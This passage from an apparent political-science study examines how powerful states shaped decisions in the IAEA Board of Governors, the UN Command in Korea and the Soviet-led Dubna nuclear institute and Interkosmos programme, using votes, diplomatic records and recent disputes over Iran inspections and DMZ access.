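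The Board could have treated South Korea the same way eight months after Libya. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, later argued that the Board should have found both South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance. Romania and Libya had accepted their referrals, but the South Korean government lobbied hard against one. South Korea was an American ally, and a referral would have been embarrassing while it was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. A state's political standing therefore probably decided whether the Board used the word "non-compliance", while the facts of each case largely explain why only Iran faced sanctions.

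The United States also suffered a defeat over Iran. In November 2003 it wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and feared that a referral would wreck the deal. The Board "strongly deplored" Iran's breaches but did not find it in non-compliance. It did so only in September 2005, after Iran had resumed converting uranium and the Europeans had changed their minds.

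### India's votes and India's agreement

India never joined the NPT, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2005 the United States offered to resume civilian nuclear trade with it. This required a new safeguards agreement for India's civilian reactors, which the Board approved without a vote on 1 August 2008. The agreement covers only the facilities that India chooses to list, so its military plants remain outside. A month after the Board's approval, the 45 countries that coordinate nuclear exports exempted India from their rules, following heavy American lobbying.

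Iran and India were in different legal positions because Iran had broken an agreement it had signed, while India had never promised to give up nuclear weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who was then director general, supported the Indian deal because it would put more reactors under inspection. Pakistan warned that the deal could feed an arms race but did not block the consensus.

India's political standing probably helps explain the exemption, since Pakistan was also outside the treaty and received no such offer. The United States also linked the deal to India's conduct on the Board. In January 2006, days before the vote to refer Iran, the American ambassador in New Delhi said publicly that the deal would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India voted for the referral, as it had for the finding in September, and said that it had made its own decision. The referral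 received 27 votes, so India's was not decisive, but the ambassador's statement is unusually open evidence of how a state with one of the Board's 35 votes can seek the votes of other members.

### Iraq and the choice of a director general

The IAEA contradicted the United States over Iraq, which is evidence that the United States did not control the agency's findings. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when the American government was claiming that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of this. The documents behind the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and the aluminium tubes that American officials had described as centrifuge parts were more likely for rockets. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. An American-led search after the war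 confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991.

The case fits the definition of a conflict only loosely, because the Board did not vote on the findings. It still shows that the staff could contradict the strongest member, the United States, on a question of war. But the United States did not need the agency's agreement to act, so the findings could deny it legitimacy without stopping it.

ElBaradei's second term was due to end in 2005. The United States opposed a third, officially because it thought heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two. It also considered him too soft on Iran, and the *Washington Post* reported that American officials had searched intercepted telephone calls for material against him. No rival candidate came forward, and other governments, including close American allies, would not join the campaign against him. After ElBaradei met Secretary of State Condoleezza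 Rice in June 2005, the United States dropped its objection and the Board reappointed him unanimously. Because American opposition was documented beforehand, the reappointment was a clear defeat for the dominant member.

The IAEA's first director general was an American, and his successors have been two Swedes, an Egyptian, a Japanese and an Argentine. No state has a customary right to the post like the one the United States has to the presidency of the World Bank. Custom has more influence on who fills the posts below. In recent decades an American has usually run the management department and a Russian the nuclear energy department.

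A candidate for director general needs two thirds of the votes. In July 2009 Yukiya Amano of Japan, whom the United States preferred, won exactly the 23 votes he needed against Abdul Minty of South Africa, who had more support among developing countries. According to an American diplomatic cable from October 2009, which WikiLeaks released in 2010, Amano privately told the American ambassador before taking office that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran. He added that he would have to make concessions to developing countries.

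The cables show the kind of private access that Stone's theory of informal governance would predict, but they are weaker evidence of control. The words are a diplomat's summary, and both men had reason to make the relationship sound close. Amano may also have already agreed with American policy, in which case the United States either chose its candidate well or was lucky. In 2011 he did publish a much more detailed account of Iran's suspected weapons work than ElBaradei had. But after President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, Amano's inspectors continued to report that Iran was keeping to its limits, which undercut the American case against the agreement.

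### The Iran vote of June 2025 and the war

Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019, and in 2021 it restricted inspections. The inspectors were also still asking about uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the resolution, and DW reports that it passed by 19 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso against. Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

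| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Referral to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2024 | Call to cooperate | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| June 2026 | Demand to declare uranium stocks | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Referral to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

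The Western sponsors won each of these votes with the support of more than half the Board, so none is a conflict case. Some members that abstained may have disagreed with the resolutions, but their abstentions made the resolutions easier to pass. With only three votes against in June 2025, four in favour would have been enough.

Israel attacked Iran the day after the board's June 2025 finding, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants nine days later. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of providing a pretext for the attack. The finding probably did not cause Israel's attack, since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, but it may have made the attack easier to justify. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Argentine director general, said during the fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, which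 did not support Israel's case for attacking.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 and agreed in September on how inspections would resume. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the Board passed another resolution in November and Iran then cancelled the agreement. By then UN sanctions had already returned under the 2015 nuclear deal. The deal required the Security Council to vote to keep sanctions lifted if a participant complained of a serious breach, and Britain, France and Germany had complained. A permanent member could therefore restore sanctions by vetoing that vote, but could not use its veto to prevent their return. Russia and China called this procedure invalid.

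The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). China, Russia and Niger voted against the referral. New punishments are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

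By November 2026 the inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. Since the attacks of June 2025 they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. The inspectors also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit on the day Israel attacked.

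The two sides disagree about whether the agency is impartial. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, called the September referral a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's independence. In November he said that blaming Iran for the break in inspections reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also fears that information it gives to inspectors could leak, and it objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. It told the agency it would resume meeting its obligations when conditions allowed.

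In June 2025 the Board's majority passed a resolution praising the staff's "professional, independent and impartial efforts" (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). In October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented access (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

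Both accounts can be partly right. Iran has not shown that the inspectors' measurements were false, and its duty to account for its uranium does not depend on who sits on the Board. But two of the governments demanding access had bombed or supported the bombing of sites under the agency's inspection, and the Board has not censured any state for the attacks. Grossi also has personal reasons to be careful, because Argentina nominated him for UN secretary-general in November 2025 and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto him.

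## The UN Command in Korea: an international mandate under one state's command

The United Nations Command fought the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 and still supervises the truce. It has a UN name and flag and 18 member countries, but an American general has always led it, on orders from Washington. It has no equivalent of the board of delegates from 35 governments that oversees the IAEA's inspectors.

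### What Resolution 84 created

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and two days later the Security Council recommended that UN members help to repel the attack. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 7 July 1950* (1950), also called Resolution 84, dealt with who would lead them. Its first two paragraphs welcome the support and note the offers of help. In the other four, the Council:

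- recommended that members put their forces under "a unified command under the United States"
- asked the United States to name the commander
- authorised the command to fly the UN flag, at its discretion, beside the national flags
- asked the United States for reports "as appropriate"

The Security Council stated only a broad aim, to repel the attack and restore peace and security in the area, and it set no end date. It did not reserve the right to approve plans or replace the commander, and it created no UN body to give orders. It could have added any of these controls later, but only if the United States did not veto them.

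The vote was 7 to 0, with Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstaining. The Soviet Union could have vetoed the resolution but was boycotting the Council over China's seat. The resolution needed seven votes in the Council, which then had 11 members, so any one of the six governments that voted with the United States could have defeated it by abstaining.

Some of those six had wanted a UN body. On 3 July the secretary-general, Trygve Lie, suggested a committee to coordinate offers of help and receive the commander's reports. Britain and France were sympathetic, as was Norway according to *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, a volume on multinational operations. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected. *A New Confidence*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, says they feared that even a committee that didn't try to control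 operations at first might do so later.

The US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Mission*, a telegram from early July, records that Secretary of State Dean Acheson preferred a draft resolution that ended at paragraph 6. If "strong pressure" for a committee developed, his diplomats could add paragraphs 7 and 8, which created one. The adopted resolution has six paragraphs and creates no committee. Because the text gave the United States so much, Acheson also wanted a friendly member to introduce it, and Britain and France did.

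The telegram predates the vote, so the dispute over the design of the command is well documented. The United States won that dispute. Its partners had enough votes to insist on a committee, but only the United States had large forces close enough to save South Korea.

### The chain of command

Truman chose General Douglas MacArthur, who already led American forces in the Far East, as commander. The president sent orders to MacArthur through the Joint Chiefs, and the army's chief of staff handled most of the business. MacArthur's existing headquarters in Tokyo also became the UN Command's headquarters, with mostly the same staff. He later told the Senate that his connection with the UN was "largely nominal" and that the controls over him would have been the same if all his troops had been American.

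The reports to the Security Council also went through the American government. MacArthur sent one to the Joint Chiefs every two weeks. They forwarded it through the Defense and State departments to the American delegation, which presented it to the Council. The Joint Chiefs could change a report for political reasons, though they promised to consult MacArthur first.

On 14 July President Syngman Rhee of South Korea assigned command of all his forces to MacArthur for as long as the fighting lasted. South Korea was not a UN member and had no vote on these decisions, but it eventually supplied most of the troops.

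| Contributor | Personnel at the armistice, July 1953 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 591,000 | 63% |
| United States | 302,000 | 32% |
| Britain | 14,200 | 1.5% |
| Canada | 6,100 | 0.7% |
| Turkey | 5,500 | 0.6% |
| Twelve other countries | 13,800 | 1.5% |

Excluding South Korea's forces, the United States supplied 88 percent of the troops. It also supplied more than 90 percent of the air power and most of the ships. The other 15 countries could have withdrawn all their troops without crippling the war effort.

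The allied contingents had political weight out of proportion to their size. In July 1950 the army told MacArthur to avoid any appearance of unilateral American action and to stress repeatedly that he was supporting the Security Council. The State Department wanted weekly reports to the Council for the same reason. A public break with Britain or Canada would have damaged the international standing that the United States had gone to the UN to obtain.

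### When the allies changed American decisions

During the war, the State Department regularly briefed the ambassadors of the countries with troops in Korea. The allies could object at these briefings, in their own capitals or at the UN, but the United States did not need their consent.

**The advance to the Chinese border.** Most allies supported the move into North Korea in October 1950, after the General Assembly had passed a resolution calling for stability throughout Korea. According to U.S. State Department records, talks on the British draft of that resolution included discussion of an interim committee that would advise the command and approve its short-term actions. But the committee the Assembly set up could only consult and advise.

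By November MacArthur's troops were nearing the Yalu River, which forms most of the border with China, and had already fought Chinese soldiers. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, proposed stopping short of the river and leaving a demilitarised strip. Acheson asked him to hold the proposal back, and MacArthur compared the idea to appeasing Hitler at Munich. On 24 November MacArthur began what he hoped would be the final offensive. China attacked in force the next night and drove the UN troops out of North Korea within weeks.

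Some American officials, like Britain, had argued unsuccessfully for stopping short of the Yalu River. The Joint Chiefs suggested to MacArthur that he halt on high ground before reaching it, but he refused, and they did not order him to. Even the United States, which held the UN mandate, therefore had loose control of its general.

**Air pursuit into China.** Chinese and Soviet-built fighters were attacking from bases across the Yalu, where American pilots were not allowed to follow. In November 1950 senior American officials favoured letting pilots chase them into Chinese airspace for a few minutes. Acheson first asked six allied governments, which all objected, and the United States dropped the plan. The ban remained official policy, though some pilots later crossed the river anyway.

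This is the clearest allied success of the war. The United States asked its allies before committing itself, and they all gave the same answer. By contrast, only Britain pressed hard for the buffer zone, and MacArthur was already preparing his offensive.

**Atomic weapons.** On 30 November Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb had always been under consideration, and he seemed to leave the decision to the commander in the field. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days. Truman told him privately that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain, but Acheson and other advisers kept the promise out of the communiqué, which included only Truman's hope that he would never need the bomb and his desire to keep Attlee informed.

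The United States never used atomic bombs in Korea, but this is poor evidence that Attlee influenced the decision. American planners saw few suitable targets and wanted to save a limited stock for a war with the Soviet Union. The communiqué did not prevent Truman from sending atomic bombs to the western Pacific in April 1951.

**Condemning China.** The allies had more leverage in the General Assembly, where the United States needed their votes. In January 1951 it wanted the Assembly to name China an aggressor and prepare sanctions. To keep its allies' support, it first voted for a ceasefire plan that included talks on Taiwan and on China's UN seat. Acheson expected China to reject the plan, and it did. The Assembly condemned China on 1 February, but only after the allies had obtained an amendment that could delay the work on sanctions.

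Truman decided early in 1952 that no prisoner of war should be sent home against his will. China and North Korea wanted all their prisoners back, and this dispute prolonged the war by more than a year. America's allies accepted the principle but pressed for a compromise on how to apply it. Late in 1952 India proposed handing the prisoners who refused to return to a commission of neutral countries. Acheson disliked the first version, but Britain and Canada worked to save it. The UN General Assembly adopted the proposal after changes that satisfied the Americans.

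In May 1953 American negotiators offered harsher terms than those in India's plan. Britain, Canada and India protested, and on 25 May the Americans returned to something close to the Indian plan, which China and North Korea largely accepted in June. President Eisenhower also wanted to end the war and was hinting at escalation if the talks failed, so allied pressure was one cause among several.

The allies had little influence when the United States did not consult them. In June 1952, American aircraft bombed power stations on the Yalu River, days after the British defence minister had visited the command. Officers there had not told him about the raid. After an uproar in the British Parliament, the United States accepted a British deputy chief of staff at the headquarters. This gave Britain earlier information but no right to stop an attack.

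Rhee got more than any of them, because he could wreck the armistice. He wanted to fight on until Korea was united. On 18 June 1953 his guards released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners whom the two sides had just agreed to hand to the neutral commission. The United States then promised him a defence treaty, economic aid and a larger army in return for not obstructing the truce, which he never signed. He did not control the war, even though he supplied 63 percent of the troops, but the Americans could not leave safely without his cooperation.

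Historians generally agree that consultation sometimes restrained the United States, but they disagree about how much. William Stueck, in his international history of the war, gives the allies and the UN considerable credit for preventing a wider conflict. Rosemary Foot puts more weight on divisions within the American government. The two explanations are compatible, since allies tended to succeed when some American officials already agreed with them. Lebe, in a dissertation on Truman and the UN, concludes that the United States had solid majorities there but sometimes had to modify its policy to keep them.

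The allies had influence when the United States needed something they could withhold, such as a vote, public support or cooperation with the truce. None of this restraint came from Resolution 84, which made an American-led war legitimate in the eyes of many governments but gave the Security Council no control over how the United States fought.

### A UN name without UN control

The command outlived the war because it had signed the armistice and had duties under it. On 18 November 1975 the General Assembly passed two rival resolutions on the command's future. The United States supported one, which urged talks so that the command could close by 1 January 1976 if other arrangements kept the armistice in force. North Korea's supporters backed the other, which called for closing the command and withdrawing all foreign troops under the UN flag. Such Assembly resolutions are not binding, and neither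 took effect.

In 1994 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wrote to North Korea's foreign minister that the Security Council had never made the command a UN organ under its control, and that closing it was a matter for the United States. In 2018 the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Council that the command was not a UN body. But according to Financial News' *After Four-Party Talks, Calls Grow for Disbanding UNC and Transferring DMZ Jurisdiction* (2026), South Korean conservatives and American military experts call it a legitimate subsidiary body and value it because it could bring in allied troops in a crisis without a new UN resolution.

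The US Joint Chiefs still direct the UN Command, and people familiar with it told Yi (*UNC's future plan on NK mine blast issue under wraps*, 2026) that it has no obligation to report armistice violations to UN bodies. It has sometimes done so, as in 2011, when the UN circulated the command's report on North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong Island at the request of the US government. The partners have gained some senior posts, including that of deputy commander, held by an Australian, Lieutenant General Scott Winter (Culley, *UNC Deputy Commander Hosts NATO Permanent Representatives*, 2026). The commander, General Xavier Brunson, also leads the American troops in South Korea and the combined American and South Korean forces.

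### Who may enter the demilitarised zone

The command's main power today is over the southern half of the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the strip about four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. This power comes from the armistice, not from Resolution 84. *UNC Statement on UNCMAC authorities and procedures* (Croizer, December 2025) cites paragraph 10 of the armistice, which makes the UN commander responsible for civil administration in the southern half of the zone. It also cites paragraph 9, under which most civilians and soldiers need specific permission from the Military Armistice Commission to enter the zone.

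The command issued that statement in response to bills before the National Assembly that would let the South Korean government, instead of the command, control non-military access to the DMZ. In January 2026 the command called the bills "completely at odds" with the armistice. The unification ministry replied that the bills required advance consultation with the command and so did not conflict with the armistice, according to The Korea Times' *Unification ministry says DMZ access bills do not conflict with armistice* (2026).

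The refusals affect ordinary government work. South Korean ministries had surveyed the zone's wildlife, forests and vanished villages each year since 2020. In *'韓은 남쪽철책부터' 유엔사 거부로 정부 DMZ조사 2년5개월째 중단*, 하 (2026) reported for the Yonhap news agency that the command stopped the surveys in May 2024, citing security, and has refused every request since. When the climate ministry tried again in May 2026, the command refused after two months, saying that a 2018 military agreement between the Koreas had lapsed. The command says it must weigh the value of research against the danger to those who enter. Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University, argues that the command is exceeding its authority by stopping work in areas already made safe, while saying too little about North Korean violations.

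US Forces Korea once gave a more favorable record, reporting that the command had approved over 93 percent of some 2,220 requests since 2018. But an approval rate counts a routine visit and a major political project equally. In August 2018 the command blocked a joint survey of North Korean railways that both Korean governments wanted, and it did not allow the survey until that winter.

The quarrel grew in October 2026, when Brunson told a conference in Washington that, from the command's perspective, South Korea "begins at the southern boundary fence" of the zone. South Korean territory extends about two kilometres north of that fence and includes an inhabited village. The command then said that it had not questioned South Korea's sovereignty. *S. Korea conveys concerns to US over USFK commander's DMZ remarks* (Bahk, 2026) cites a government source in Seoul who said that American officials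 understood and shared South Korea's objections.

It is therefore unclear whether the US government wanted this dispute, or what most of the command's other members thought about access. But the dispute shows how much a mandate can limit a host country. South Korea needs permission from a command led by an American general to count birds on land it regards as its own, whereas CERN's hosts, France and Switzerland, can refuse it permits. *Why Seoul still hasn’t succeeded in turning the DMZ* (Bosack, 2026) reports that in November South Korean officials were still frustrated at their lack of progress in turning the DMZ into a "peace zone".

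South Korea has also been trying to recover wartime control of its own forces. The UN Command held that control until 1978, when it passed to the combined command, also under an American general. South Korea regained peacetime control in 1994. Under terms agreed in 2014, the transfer of wartime control depends on South Korea's military capabilities, the allies' defences against North Korean missiles and nuclear weapons, and a favourable security environment (Teo, 2026, *DMZ dispute exposes deeper fault lines in US-South Korea alliance*). South Korea wants to finish the transfer by 2028, but the terms set no end date, unlike Comsat's contract to manage Intelsat. At the October conference, Brunson said he supported the transfer but that "conditions have changed", and a South Korean defence official answered that if the conditions kept changing, the transfer would never happen.

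## Soviet control of the Dubna institute and Interkosmos

In 1956 the Soviet Union and ten other socialist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, about 110 kilometres north of Moscow. The treaty gave the Soviet Union one vote in eleven and no veto, far less voting power than the United States later had at Intelsat. But the Soviet Union provided the site, the first accelerators, nearly half the money and, until 1989, every director.

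### How a secret laboratory became international

Soviet physicists took the idea for the Dubna institute from CERN. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov write in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* that Soviet delegates to a 1955 UN conference in Geneva heard about the plans for CERN there and proposed something similar to their government. A secret site of the Soviet atomic project already had one large accelerator, completed in 1949. A second, which would be the world's most powerful for several years, was nearly finished. The government declassified both and invited its allies to use them.

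The Soviet Union moved quickly to recruit members. The institute's first director, Dmitry Blokhintsev, recalled in memoirs quoted by its newspaper, *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*, that the head of the Soviet bomb programme told an official to write to "all the 'guys'" about an "Eastern Institute". The "guys" included Walter Ulbricht, the leader of East Germany. Almost all accepted, but Yugoslavia, which already belonged to CERN, was not interested.

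JINR's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* set the founders' shares of the cost. The Soviet Union paid 47.25 percent and China 20 percent. Six East European countries paid between 3.6 and 6.75 percent each, and Albania, North Korea and Mongolia paid 0.05 percent each. Under the agreement, a member's share could not affect its part in the institute's science or administration. Each member had one seat on the finance committee, whose chair rotated, and up to three seats on the scientific council. A majority of the members elected the director for a three-year term.

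Each member had one vote, so the Soviet Union's power to prevent or to initiate a decision by simple majority was about 0.25 on Coleman's measures, the same as Mongolia's. If votes had been proportional to contributions, it would have been 0.98. But even with one vote each, if just five of the ten partners always voted with Moscow, the six had a majority and the Soviet Union could pass or block any decision.

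Other clauses favoured the host. The director chaired the scientific council and appointed the deputy in charge of construction and operations. If the members closed the institute, the Soviet Union would get all the buildings and equipment, and the others would get money in proportion to what they had invested. The first two directors, Blokhintsev and Nikolay Bogolyubov, were Soviet and served for more than 30 years between them. Their deputies included scientists from Poland, Czechoslovakia and China.

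### China leaves and Romania stops paying

Many Soviet records on the institute are still closed or untranslated, so disputes over access, equipment or staff are hard to trace. The best evidence comes from a few government documents about two members that fell out with Moscow.

China had gained a good deal from Dubna. Wang Ganchang, a deputy director, led the group that discovered a new antiparticle there in 1960. He then went home to work on China's atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union had stopped helping with in 1959. His research at Dubna was not weapons work, but it gave him experience that China needed. *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)* (Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov, 2021) ties the Chinese scientists' work there closely to relations between the two governments, which were by then openly hostile.

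In June 1965 the institute's members met to discuss its research plan for 1966 to 1970 and changes to its organisation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Notice of the Members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1965) records that China voted against the resolutions and announced that it would leave on 1 July. The translation is unclear about the count, but it mentions ten votes and eleven delegations attended, so China was probably the only member to vote against. If the other members covered China's contribution in proportion to their own shares, its departure raised the Soviet share of the costs to about 59 percent.

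China then asked the Soviet finance ministry to return the money China had invested in the institute. The ministry refused, saying that only the organs of an international organisation could decide such a matter (USSR Ministry of Finance, 1966). The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest body, had approved this reply, so the Soviet leadership was deciding how to answer China while telling it that the decision was not a Soviet one.

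Two years later the Soviet government went further. USSR Council of Ministers' *Issue of the Joint Institute of Nuclear Research* (1968), a secret draft resolution, told the Soviet representative to argue, if China's compensation came up, that China had never left in the proper form and so owed contributions from the second half of 1965. The treaty required only written notice three months before the end of the financial year. China had announced its departure in June, so the Soviet objection was probably to the form of the notice or to the July date.

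The same resolution dealt with Romania, which had cut its contribution to 1 percent, from 5.75 percent in the treaty, without asking the others. It set out a plan in stages:

1. Soviet officials in the institute's management would sound out the other members on a new scale of contributions based on national income. They would do this "in the name of the Institute's administration".
2. If the others agreed, the Soviet representative would tell the next meeting that members could not cut their payments on their own.
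3. If Romania still refused to pay its old share, he would say that the Soviet Union was willing to consider the new scale.

The first step is clear evidence that a state used the management of an international body as its own staff, which CERN's convention forbids. The third was a concession prepared in advance. It would probably also have cost Moscow money, because a scale based on income would have again raised the share paid by the Soviet Union, whose economy was much larger than those of the other remaining members combined.

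Neither dispute is a full conflict case, because the Soviet Union faced only one member in each, rather than most of them. It is unclear how the dispute with Romania ended. But both disputes show that a partner could resist without winning a vote, by withholding money or leaving.

### Who set the research programme

Under the 1968 resolution, the Soviet representative was also to follow proposals for the institute's long-term plans from the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the nuclear weapons programme. The proposals covered a new reactor, better accelerators and computers for analysing data. New investment between 1971 and 1975 was capped at 70 million roubles, and running costs were to rise by no more than 25 to 28 percent. The Politburo of the CPSU Central Committee's *The Issue of the Joint Institute of Nuclear Research* (1968) records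 that the draft was approved on 7 October.

Every government instructs its delegates, as the United States did at the Intelsat talks. The Soviet Union was unusual because the ministry that helped write the instructions also controlled the investment money of the largest contributor. The resolution suggests that the partners could add little that Moscow would not pay for. It does not prove that Moscow overrode them, because they may well have wanted the same reactor.

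The Soviet Union also built its next large accelerator outside the institute, near Serpukhov, south of Moscow. In 1967 it reached 70 billion electronvolts, seven times the design energy of Dubna's largest accelerator. It belonged to a Soviet national laboratory, and scientists from Dubna used it under an agreement between the laboratory and the institute. CERN negotiated its own access. The partners' votes at Dubna gave them no say over the most powerful accelerator in the bloc, although there is no evidence in the record that the Soviet Union built it elsewhere for that reason.

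### Interkosmos: shared experiments on Soviet rockets

In 1965 the Soviet Union invited its allies to cooperate in space, and in April 1967 they met in Moscow and agreed on the programme that became Interkosmos. It had no joint budget and owned no rockets. National committees proposed experiments, and joint working groups of specialists discussed them. Each country paid for its own instruments, and the Soviet Union provided the rockets and most of the spacecraft without charge. The first satellite, launched in October 1969, carried Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak instruments to study the sun.

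This arrangement gave smaller countries access to space that they could not have afforded alone. East Germany's Carl Zeiss works built a camera that photographed the Earth in six bands of light and flew on a Soviet spacecraft in 1976. Czechoslovakia's first satellite, Magion, went up with a larger Interkosmos satellite in 1978. But the partners, unlike Western Europe, never built their own rocket, and Western export controls made it hard for them to turn to the United States. The Soviet Union therefore had even more control over their launches than the United States had over Symphonie's.

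In 1976 the Soviet Union offered to fly cosmonauts from the partner countries. Each government nominated candidates, mostly military pilots, who trained near Moscow under Soviet instructors. Between March 1978 and May 1981 nine of them flew, each with a Soviet commander. Eight spent about a week in orbit visiting the Salyut 6 space station. The other, a Bulgarian, had to turn back after an engine failed.

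Vladimír Remek of Czechoslovakia flew first and became the first person in space who was neither Soviet nor American. Many people saw the choice of his country as a gesture ten years after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968. The last six countries flew in Russian alphabetical order, so Romania's place at the end does not by itself suggest a punishment for its independence.

The guests ran experiments that their countries' scientists had prepared and came home as national heroes. None commanded a spacecraft or joined a long-term crew. In a popular joke, Remek returned with red hands because the Soviet crew slapped them whenever he reached for a switch.

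Rank depended on who owned the spacecraft, in the West as well as the East. In 1983 Ulf Merbold, a West German, became the first European Space Agency astronaut to fly on the Space Shuttle. Europe had built the Spacelab laboratory on board, but the United States owned the shuttle and the commander was American.

### Did bloc discipline make the rules matter less?

Most of the channels of Soviet control also existed in American-led bodies. Comsat wrote Intelsat's proposals, Soviet managers ran Dubna, and both superpowers used their rockets to set terms. The main difference was what partners could do with their formal rights. Intelsat's partners bargained as a group, obtained an outside review of Comsat as manager, and used a scheduled renegotiation to replace it. Dubna's partners had stronger formal rights, with equal votes from the start, but their treaty set no date for reviewing the rules.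 Most of their governments also depended on the Soviet Union for security, and some for survival. The Politburo approved its instructions on Romania seven weeks after Soviet and allied troops occupied Czechoslovakia.

The end of the bloc offers a rough test of how much this discipline mattered. In 1989, as the Soviet Union was loosening its hold on Eastern Europe, a Hungarian, Dezső Kiss, became the institute's director. The treaty had always allowed the members to elect someone from outside the Soviet Union, so politics had probably kept them from doing so earlier. But every director since 1992 has been Russian, even though Moscow can no longer discipline its partners in the same way. Russia's funding and its position as host seem to have been enough for it to hold the post. The test is imperfect because many of the countries most likely to object had left.

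### Dubna after the Soviet Union

East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, Hungary gave up full membership, and several former Soviet republics joined. The institute also gained more legal independence. Under its charter (JINR 1999), the institute's rules take priority over the host state's law, whereas ITER must follow French law on nuclear safety.

The Dubna institute had 19 members when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Courthouse News. Ukraine, Poland and the Czech Republic left that December, and Moldova has also left. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) lists 15 remaining members, including Slovakia and North Korea, which are suspended. Apart from Russia, the only founders still active are Bulgaria, Mongolia and Romania.

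| | 1956 | 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 | 15, two of them suspended |
| Moscow's representatives on the governing committee | 1 of 11 | 1 of 15 |
| Moscow's share of the budget | 47.25% | Over 80% |
| Director | Soviet | Russian |

Hryn'ova, a particle physicist in France, is a strong critic of the Dubna institute, but her figures on its budget and staff come mostly from the institute itself. In 2023 it had a budget of almost $200 million and about 5,000 staff, 93 percent of them Russian citizens. By the measure that CERN uses, Russia's share of the staff is at most about 1.2 times its share of the budget, compared with 2.72 for France at CERN. Russia has most of the jobs because it provides most of the budget. Each member state that leaves increases Russia's dominance, because the institute loses both a contributor and a possible opponent of Russia.

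The institute has sometimes favoured Russia over Ukraine, which was a member until 2022. It owns a resort in Crimea, where it kept holding conferences after Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014, and it regularly described the resort as being in Russia. Russian ministers also present the institute's work as a national achievement. In September 2026 a deputy prime minister announced that the institute's new collider, NICA, would start up by the end of the year, alongside new equipment at a Russian national reactor, according to Interfax's *В России запустят 20 экспериментальных станций на реакторе ПИК и коллайдер NICA* (2026).

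China has returned as a "partner country", not a member. JINR (2026) reported the fourth meeting of a joint committee with China, held in Wuhan. As a partner, China can work on the institute's projects without resuming its old share of the costs, but it has no vote.

### CERN's separate treatment of Dubna

CERN and the Dubna institute became observers at each other's councils in 2014. The European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* reports that in March 2022 CERN suspended the institute's observer status and stopped using its own at the institute. In June CERN said it would end its agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024, but it put off a decision on Dubna, whose agreement ran until January 2025.

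CERN ended its agreements with Russia and Belarus. It kept the one with Dubna, though the measures of March 2022 remain in place, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. Hryn'ova writes that the Dubna agreement now runs until January 2030. In November 2025, CERN's database listed 244 Dubna researchers and family members with access to its site.

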